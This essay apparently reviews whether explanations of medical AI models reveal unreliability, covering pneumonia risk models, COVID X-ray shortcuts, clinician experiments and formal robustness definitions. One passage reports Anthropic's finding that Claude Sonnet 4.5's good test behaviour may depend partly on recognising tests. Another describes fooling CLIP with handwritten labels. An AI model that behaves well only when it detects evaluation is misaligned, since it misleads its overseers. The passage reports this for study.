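Here E[y] is the patient's probability of dying, and g converts it into log odds, a scale on which separate influences can be added. β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the number of points to add or subtract for one feature, such as age or temperature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that does the same for a pair of features. Training finds the shapes of the curves from the data. The model contains nothing else, so a person can inspect all of it by looking at the graphs.

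For example, a total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. If the asthma graph subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure), an otherwise average patient's risk drops to 7.6%. A doctor who thinks this is wrong can set the graph to zero, which returns the risk to 10%, or redraw it to add 0.3, which raises the risk to 13%.

The data covered 14,199 patients, nearly 11% of whom died, and included 46 features for each patient. The model had 56 graphs, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. On the 4,352 patients held back for testing, it scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests, which combine many decision trees (0.846). Making the model readable therefore did not reduce its accuracy here.

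The new model learned the asthma pattern too. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care explained these as well, and recommended investigating before repairing the model. If they are right, the earlier team's worry was justified, because the neural network had trained on data containing dangerous patterns that the readable rules had not revealed.

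One graph also illustrates Nusser's concern about regions without data. No patient in the data had a heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates were recorded as zero. The curve still assigns a risk to that range, though no data supports it. In a neural network, this gap would have been very hard to notice.

But seeing a feature is not always enough to judge it. The age curve rises suddenly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might be due to retirement, which can change people's activity or insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. The graphs show correlations, and adding or removing a feature would change the graphs of some others. This is presumably one reason Caruana advises against simply deleting asthma from the data. The same pattern could then remain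 in another column, such as inhaler prescriptions, where it would be harder to see.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast costs, and has no influence on treatment, would get better forecasts by leaving the pattern in. The doctors could reject it only because they knew the model would be used to decide who got a hospital bed.

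### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. In Rudin's view, a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and its reader does not know which cases those are.

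Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure, many models usually fit about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Reading a model also helps its developers find errors in their data, which can make the next version more accurate. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* makes a milder version of the recommendation, that forgoing deep learning may be better for some high-stakes decisions.

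The pneumonia results support Rudin on both counts, but they come from a fairly small problem. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of the same type to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they presented the six terms that contributed most to that patient's risk, rather than all of them. This is a reasonable way to explain a prediction, but a reader could easily miss a dangerous term that affects only a rare group of patients. The model is still readable in principle, but probably no one would read all of it.

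Interpretable models are harder still to build for images. A single pixel has no fixed meaning, so a doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing its effect. Rudin has argued that interpretable designs are possible for images too, but most people who use AI on images use deep networks and rely on post hoc explanations to check them.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) trained networks in the same way to see what they had learned. The 112,120 X-rays of people without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while the 408 X-rays of people with the disease came mostly from figures in scientific papers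 and from websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly, even if it was medically irrelevant.

The team also assembled a second collection, with X-rays only from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. On new X-rays from the collection used in training, the networks had an AUC above 0.99. On the other collection, this fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better. Networks trained on the Spanish data failed in the same way, although the team had expected those data to contain fewer shortcuts.

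Saliency maps suggested what had gone wrong. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows added to the picture, or the edges of the image. On one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the map highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these places outside the lungs, which DeGrave and Janizek, who were training as medical scientists, could recognise.

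A highlighted letter only suggests that the network relies on the side marker, so the team tested this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative X-ray's score rose by 13.85 on the log odds scale, which raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost one in two. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The positive X-ray's score fell by 5.63, but the network still classed it as positive, so it also relied on other features. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the score.

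The drop in scores at new hospitals was enough to show that the models in this study were unreliable, although people often cite the study as proof that explanations catch such models. A hospital could have rejected them without saliency maps. The maps and the swaps showed why the scores dropped, so developers can see what to change in their data.

They also cast doubt on the part of the score that the models kept at new hospitals. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the machine took the X-ray, both at new hospitals and at the ones that supplied the training data. If such features correlate with COVID-19 at both, a model can pass external validation while still using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external tests alone may be insufficient and that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. The first conclusion follows from their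 results. The second is plausible, but they did not show that doctors looking at maps would catch the shortcuts that external tests miss.

The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, reported in its account of the study that multiple hospitals had deployed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net. It was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

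### Features inside larger networks

A saliency map explains one picture at a time. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) instead examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. The neurons came from CLIP, an image recognition model that OpenAI had trained on pictures together with text. For each neuron, the researchers generated an image that made it respond as strongly as possible and collected the existing pictures that activated it most. One neuron responded to spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider".

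This apparent ability to generalise is also a weakness if the model does not distinguish a word from the thing it names. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron that responded both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". When the researchers put dollar signs on a photograph of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that an apple was classified as an iPod when it carried a handwritten note reading "iPod", so an attacker needs only a pen and paper.

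It is not entirely clear how much of this discovery came from looking inside the model. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. After the team found that CLIP used text to classify images, Radford suggested studying such attacks, and Chelsea Voss confirmed by experiment that they worked. Studying the neurons showed why a label could replace an object and helped the team choose which labels to try. But a tester who had thought of putting a note on an apple could have found the same flaw without looking inside the network.

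Researchers now use similar methods on language models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic examined the model's internal features during tests designed to tempt it into harmful behaviour. Features associated with fake or suspicious situations had become more active during training. When the researchers suppressed some of these features, harmful behaviour became more frequent in some tests. Good results may therefore depend partly on signs of a test that would be absent in real use, much as with the hospital marker on an X-ray. However, suppressing features can disrupt a model in other ways, so the experiment does not measure how much worse the model would behave outside a test.

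### When nobody knows what to look for

In most of these cases the investigators started with a clue, such as a strange rule, a drop in the score or the knowledge that CLIP could read. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without such a clue. They deliberately built models with known faults and checked whether explanations revealed them.

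One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. In the training data, they stamped a hospital tag on every X-ray of a child in the "pre-puberty" group, so that the tag predicted the label. In other versions, the signal was a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to pictures from other groups made it assign more than 85% of them to the marked group. They counted a model as sound only if this figure stayed below 10% for all three signals.

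They then tried saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, concept methods and training-point rankings. Concept methods measure how strongly a model's answer depends on an idea the user names, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". Training-point rankings list the training pictures that most influenced an answer.

All three methods could expose the tag if the user already suspected it and looked at saliency maps of tagged pictures, named the tag as a concept, or requested a ranking for a tagged picture. A user who did not suspect the tag would probably look at ordinary pictures and concepts, for which the explanations did not reveal the fault. The blur was hard to detect with saliency maps or concepts even for someone who knew about it.

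Saliency maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers gave a sound model pictures with a tag, the maps often highlighted the tag even though the model did not depend on it. An examiner who rejected every model with a suspicious map would reject some good ones. Concept methods were less prone to false alarms.

The measurements of saliency maps were less negative than the conclusion drawn from them. On ordinary pictures, three of the four mapping techniques produced maps for the faulty model that only weakly resembled those for the sound one, by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But a hospital that has bought one model has no sound version to compare it with, and the faulty model's maps can differ from the sound model's without looking wrong.

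Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
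|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw an explanation rated the faulty model at 3, compared with 4 for those who saw none. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so explanations alone did not lead people to reject the model. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores leaned towards rejecting it. The participants were not experts on dogs and the task was not medical, so the result is weak evidence of how radiologists would do.

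*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to score very different kinds of explanation on the same scale. The two papers may conflict less than their titles suggest, because an explanation can contain traces of a fault that a person overlooks but a statistical comparison detects.

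Signals as faint as the blur also occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, differences in sharpness and contrast could reveal which patients had COVID-19. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts. The study used "detectives", models that each detect one kind of shortcut, so here too someone first had to think of sharpness as a possible shortcut.

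Brookings describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations, in which explanations mainly helped engineers check their own models and find spurious correlations. Engineers can test a suspicion with an experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers, but a doctor or official who receives a finished model with a few sample explanations usually cannot.

### What it means to find nothing

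A claim of robustness covers every input within some range of conditions, so one confirmed failure within that range refutes it. Finding no failure does not establish the claim, because the examiner may have missed one or used a method that could not detect it. OpenAI's researchers never found a neuron for San Francisco in CLIP, even though CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there. They concluded that the network stored the information in a more complicated form. A dangerous shortcut could be just as hard to find.

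A suspicious highlight can be a false alarm, so refuting a claim of robustness requires changing the highlighted feature and checking whether the output changes. The failure also has to matter for that claim. The asthma pattern, for example, would not count against an insurer's forecast.

An inspection that finds no flaws is still some evidence that a model is sound, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often the examiners catch flawed models. In an interview with NCMJ, a medical journal, Caruana said that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. Suppose the share is lower, and 80 out of 100 models have a serious flaw. Suppose also that examiners catch 30% of the flawed models and never reject a sound one. They reject 24 models and pass 76, of which 56 are flawed. A model that passes therefore still has a 74% chance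 of being flawed, only slightly lower than the 80% chance before inspection. If the examiners caught 95% of the flawed models, they would pass only 24 models, four of them flawed, and the chance would fall to 17%.

Nusser's small drawings and Caruana's 56 graphs are meant to reach the higher figure by showing the expert the whole model. They can fail if the expert cannot interpret a jump at age 86. Saliency maps show the expert much less of the model, and the dog-breed experiment does not show how many flawed models a doctor would catch with them.

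## Do domain experts notice an unreliable model when they are shown explanations?

An expert can use explanations for three tasks. A radiologist might use a saliency map to decide whether to accept a model's answer for one patient. Experts at a hospital might look through a collection of maps to decide whether to use the model at all. Or they might use the explanations to work out which patients the model will get wrong, such as those over 80.

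Robustness also concerns cases that nobody has seen yet, so only judging the whole model and predicting its failures bear on it directly. A radiologist who rejects a wrong answer may have seen the right one on the X-ray and have no idea how the model will perform on future cases. Judging single answers still matters when a hospital leaves the final decision to doctors, because patients may be safe even with a fragile model if the doctors catch its errors.

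*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two established ways to test how people judge a whole model. In the first, participants see the predictions and explanations of a model with a known fault, and say what is wrong with its reasons and whether they would trust it. In the second, they choose between two models with similar scores, only one of which has the fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants played quality testers at an imaginary company and rated how likely they were to recommend an animal classifier for sale. Adebayo and colleagues followed this design in the dog-breed experiment, in which explanations alone did not lead people to reject a faulty model.

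Unlike that study, the experiments below tested domain experts (doctors, optometrists and factory workers), but they all measured how people handled single outputs. They are therefore better evidence about whether experts catch errors than about how many flawed models experts would reject.

### A faulty model in the hospital

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians a deliberately faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and the study ran from April 2022 to January 2023. The experiment used nine short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary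 disease was the cause.

The clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without AI, to measure how well they did alone. For the next six, they saw a model's ratings for the three diseases, three times from a reasonably accurate model and three times from a biased one. In the last vignette, a hypothetical colleague gave advice. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's ratings and 231 to see only the ratings.

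*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were saliency maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in very old patients. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had meant these maps to be obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice.

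The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with it.

| AI model | Ratings only | Ratings and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw the maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the table differs slightly because of rounding), but the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps could have restored more than half of the lost accuracy or reduced accuracy slightly further. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than the data support. But even at the favourable end of the estimate, clinicians with maps did 4.9 points worse than clinicians with no AI.

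The biased model's ratings mainly lowered the clinicians' specificity, so they more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. The experiment measured single diagnoses, but it comes closer than most to testing whether clinicians can judge the whole model, because the fault persisted across cases. Anyone who noticed that a map highlighted the bones had a reason to distrust the next rating too. But the clinicians saw only three biased cases, mixed with three sound ones, so they had few chances to see a pattern. They were also answering a web survey, were younger than average, and were not the specialists most likely to understand such maps.

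However, specialists also follow AI advice when it is wrong, a tendency called over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The explanations in Jabbour's experiment had to overcome a similar tendency.

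However, doctors can make the same error as an AI without over-relying on it, because some patients are hard for both to diagnose. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who saw no suggestion also gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47, and the difference was not significant.

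Doctors may hardly look at explanations when they most need them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite with a mannequin for a patient. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed them a fictional AI's recommended doses, which were either safe or unsafe, along with four kinds of explanation. After seeing these, the doctors could change their doses.

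The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. The explanations got 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not an appreciable difference. It seems the doctors noticed an odd dose by comparing it with their own view of the patient, and did not turn to the explanation to find out what was wrong. But the sample was too small to rule out a real difference in how often they looked at the explanations, and because all four explanations appeared together, Nagendran and colleagues could not determine the effect of each one alone.

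### Seeing the whole model

Saliency maps only approximate what a model does, so inaccuracies in the maps might explain these disappointing results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by showing people the entire model. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results.

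Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its prediction. The formula used two features for some participants, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and eight for others. The researchers matched the versions closely, so they predicted the same price for nearly every apartment and differed only in presentation.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high, to see who would correct the price.

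In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But people who could see a formula corrected the price of the odd apartment less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had the same result. So people who can predict a model's output can't necessarily tell when it will be wrong. Predicting the output may even make errors harder to notice, since somebody who has just worked out the model's high price has that number in mind when making their own estimate.

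Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the other two experiments to look for the cause. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they saw any model, and those who then saw the formula were no longer at a disadvantage. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For them, seeing the formula made no significant difference, but for the rest it still did harm. The researchers think that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them.

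The researchers themselves had used the formula as Nusser hoped experts would use small models. They read it, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and made up a case that exposed the fault. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The visible formula helped the researchers find a failure in advance, but it hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another. The participants' poor results do not refute Nusser's argument, which concerns examining a model in advance, but they do count against the hope that a readable model will keep its everyday users alert.

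In one comparison, professionals did no better with a readable model. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024) asked 87 optometrists how soon patients should see a specialist in glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The optometrists worked alone, with only an AI recommendation, with a recommendation and the three features that influenced it most, or with a readable scorecard whose points they could add up themselves. They were right 50.8% of the time alone and 59.9% with AI, although the AI was right 80% of the time. They liked the scorecard best, but it did not change how often they agreed with the AI.

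Other researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Predicting behaviour is closer to judging robustness than accepting or rejecting an answer is, but it tests robustness only if the new inputs include some on which the model fails. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on models that classify text or tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method that refers to typical examples helped people predict how an output would change when the input changed.

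Language models' explanations of their own behaviour do not seem to make them more predictable. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five AI models tried to predict how another model would respond to altered versions of a prompt, with and without that model's explanation of its behaviour. The ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. When researchers trained the model to explain itself better, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. People might react differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be harder to mislead.

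### Experiments in which explanations helped

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, got much better results from two groups of experts. At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, 48 workers checked pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, at about ten seconds each. In the other experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had them. In both experiments, a comparison group saw only an AI score from 0 to 100 for each picture, while the other group also saw a coloured map of the areas the score was based on.

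The table gives the average results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that people recognised as faulty and the share of good items that they recognised as good.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
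| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers and 4.7 for the radiologists, and neither group took longer to decide. Both groups were experienced and did tasks very close to their ordinary work, so the gains deserve as much weight as the failures in Jabbour's experiment.

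The last row matters most for detecting an unreliable model. Workers with maps overruled more of the AI's mistakes, while radiologists with maps overruled fewer. The radiologists improved because they rejected fewer correct predictions. They found no more lesions than before, but raised fewer false alarms. A hospital would welcome that, but it does not show that the radiologists became better at noticing when the AI was wrong.

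Neither figure in the last row is very reliable. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five pictures in each experiment, missing two faults and raising three false alarms. If it had been wrong about five different pictures, the result for either the radiologists or the workers might have been reversed.

In April 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a similar test of written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, by then long superseded, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

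Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. The list of five gave no significant benefit over working without AI.

Radiologists followed wrong advice less often when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning than when it listed five diagnoses, but about as often as when it gave only a diagnosis. They followed wrong step-by-step advice in 30% of cases, the list's wrong first choice in 63% to 80%, and a wrong bare diagnosis in 25% to 31%. The list may have done worse because five diagnoses look complete, so readers stop considering others. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians recognise and correct the AI's errors, but these figures support that only in comparison with the list.

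Part of the 7.2 points came from the AI, which was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every group, they found no significant effect, though they point out that this leaves out cases in which AI made the most difference. The experiment had only 23 or 24 radiologists in each of these two groups, too few to settle the matter. It shows that reasoning in words can make doctors more accurate, but not whether it helps them catch mistakes.

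Some evidence suggests that explanations can help even lay people notice an unreliable model. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that explanations helped people reading radiology reports correct their own wrong judgements, including when the AI's recommendation was also wrong. The explanations seem to have worked by prompting people to check their own thinking. The good results in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* cannot answer the question, because the researchers used only correct AI advice.

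### The defence of post hoc explanations

Critics such as Rudin object that a post hoc explanation does not reproduce the model's actual reasoning. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept this but argue that such explanations are still useful. Doctors' explanations often fail to match the mental processes behind their judgements, but colleagues rely on them. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. So an explanation may misdescribe the model and still improve what its reader does.

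Hatherley and colleagues claim that explanations have three main benefits. Explanations can help users understand a system well enough to predict how its output would change with different inputs. They can make doctors working with AI more accurate. They can also help doctors justify a decision, especially together with information about who built the system, how well it has performed and where it is weak. Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that opacity is a single problem with a single solution.

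For accuracy, they rely on the 4.7-point gain by Senoner's radiologists. They also quote Senoner and colleagues to explain the clinicians' success, saying that experts who saw explanations of the model's predictions were "more likely to overrule them when they were wrong". In the original, that sentence directly follows the factory results, and it fits only the factory workers. The radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions with maps (50.8%) than without them (57.7%). The best evidence for the defence therefore supports the claim that maps make doctors more accurate on average, but not that maps help them tell good outputs from bad ones.

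The claim about prediction would matter more for robustness if it held up. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change. Hase and Bansal found this improvement for only one of the five methods they tested. The safest reading is that some explanations of some models help people make these predictions, and that a hospital would have to test its own models and explanations.

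The comparison with human colleagues is harder to assess. A consultant's explanations need not be perfect, so it is fair to ask why an AI's must be. But hospitals hire consultants for their examinations, references and results rather than their explanations, and some philosophers think doctors should likewise judge AI by its test record. Hatherley and colleagues would not object, since they want explanations alongside such records and ask for continued monitoring after a system goes into use.

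They also concede that post hoc explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations. This matters little for their purpose, because an imperfect aid can still be useful. But a model's robustness depends partly on whether it relies on spurious correlations, so their defence doesn't show that explanations can establish robustness. A doctor could reasonably welcome saliency maps at work and still refuse to accept them as evidence that the model is sound.

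### Why the results differ

Averaged over many experiments, explanations have almost no effect on how well people and AI perform together. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that found no significant difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a typical case. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and saliency maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not significant. An average near zero can still include large effects in opposite directions, and the individual experiments suggest what causes them.

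One likely cause is what the explanation shows. In the factory, the map marked where the AI suspected a defect, so a worker could check that spot for a missing component without thinking about the AI. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task online with people who had no factory experience, the map still improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the workers'. So the map probably helped more by showing people where to look than by letting experts examine the AI's reasons. Jabbour's clinicians had a harder job, because to benefit from a map that highlighted bones, they had to realise that bones were a bad reason for diagnosing pneumonia and then decide how much of the rating to discard.

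*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) compared several kinds of explanation by having 85 doctors and medical students each judge 80 chest X-rays with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. The participants saw the model's finding alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both. When the model was wrong, people who saw only the written explanation did 6.2 points worse than people who saw only the map and 7.3 points worse than people who saw both, apparently because the fluent medical prose persuaded them.

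Whether people notice an error also depends on how accurate the explanation is. Three experienced radiologists rated how much correct medical information each of Kayser's explanations contained. Explanations helped most when their quality matched that of the advice. A poor explanation helped people notice a wrong answer, and a good one gave them confidence in a right answer. In those cases, a map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. But when a wrong answer came with a text explanation full of true statements, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than if they saw no explanation.

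This is a serious problem because errors from spurious correlations can look plausible. Old people get pneumonia, so a model that diagnoses it in everyone over 80 will often seem sensible when a doctor looks at a single patient. It is much easier to check whether a circuit board is missing a component. Doctors also can't know in advance whether an explanation is helpful or misleading, since that depends on whether the AI is right, which is what they are trying to find out.

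People's opinions of explanations are little help in choosing between them. Kayser's participants liked the written explanations best, although these did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, and the intensive-care doctors' ratings were unrelated to how often they had looked at the explanations. Surveys in which clinicians say they understand and trust saliency maps are therefore weak evidence that the maps work.

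Training and experience probably make some difference. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong mammogram suggestions better than beginners, though they still gave the right rating less than half the time. Warnings can help too, as in the dog-breed study. Vicente and Matute had students diagnose an imaginary disease with a biased AI. Students told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its errors than students told that it was right 80% of the time, although both statements mean the same. A general warning about AI mistakes also helped, but students who received it still made more errors than students who worked without the AI.

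Whether experts notice an unreliable model may depend on how much time they have and when they see its advice. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that an explanation condenses a case into a neat story, and that people in a hurry then look for evidence that fits it. Senoner's radiologists spent about ten seconds on each X-ray, which is enough to glance at a highlighted spot but hardly enough to question the model's reasons. Hatherley and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, making users form their own judgement first. This removed the disadvantage of the visible formula in the apartment experiments, but it does not always work. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, none of three ways of delaying the AI's advice significantly improved people's overall performance. People who could ask for advice did so when they were unsure, and then followed it more readily whether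 it was right or wrong.

Working with a model for longer may not help experts notice its faults either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly labelled some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Doctors gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although both groups recovered at the same rate. The same happened in a second experiment, where the treatment did nothing for anyone. Most of the doctors saw these results patient by patient but did not use them as evidence against the AI. A fault missed before a hospital starts using a model could therefore stay hidden for a long time unless someone tracks patient outcomes.

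## When does an explanation prove that a model is robust?

A saliency map only approximates what a model does, and the doctors in Jabbour's experiment had to judge by eye whether it made sense. Some computer scientists avoid both problems by defining an explanation as a precise mathematical statement about the model, which a program can prove or refute. Such an explanation can prove that a model is robust, but usually only to small changes to a single input. Other researchers have worked out how very small networks do their task and used that knowledge to prove how accurate the networks are over all possible inputs.

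### Robustness as an empty explanation

Suppose κ (kappa) is a classifier, so that κ(x) is the class it gives to an input x. Somebody chooses a distance ε (epsilon) that limits how much the input may change. The classifier is locally robust at x if no input within that distance gets a different class:

for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then κ(x′) = κ(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. One way to measure it is to add up the absolute changes in all the features. Another, common for images, is to take the largest change, so that every pixel may become brighter or darker by up to ε at once. Any input that breaks the rule is an adversarial example, even if nobody designed it.

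Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, built an explanation out of the same parts. They look for features of x that guarantee its class as long as they keep their values. A set of features S does this if

for every x′, if x′ agrees with x on every feature in S and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then κ(x′) = κ(x)

If removing any feature from S would break the guarantee, S is a distance-restricted abductive explanation. It explains why the model predicted this class. Even so, a different explanation of the same output may have fewer features.

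Now let S be the empty set. Then x′ no longer has to agree with x on anything, so the first condition disappears, leaving the definition of local robustness. A model is therefore robust at x within ε exactly when the empty set suffices. It follows, as Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) state in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, that where no adversarial example exists, the empty set is the only abductive explanation.

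An explanation of this kind lists the features that must stay fixed to guarantee that changes up to a given size don't alter the predicted class. An empty list is the best result for safety, because it means that no such change can alter the class. If the list contains only some of the features, the model is robust to such changes in all the others as long as the listed ones stay fixed. If the list has to contain every feature, a change of this size to any one of them can be enough to alter the class.

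### A worked example

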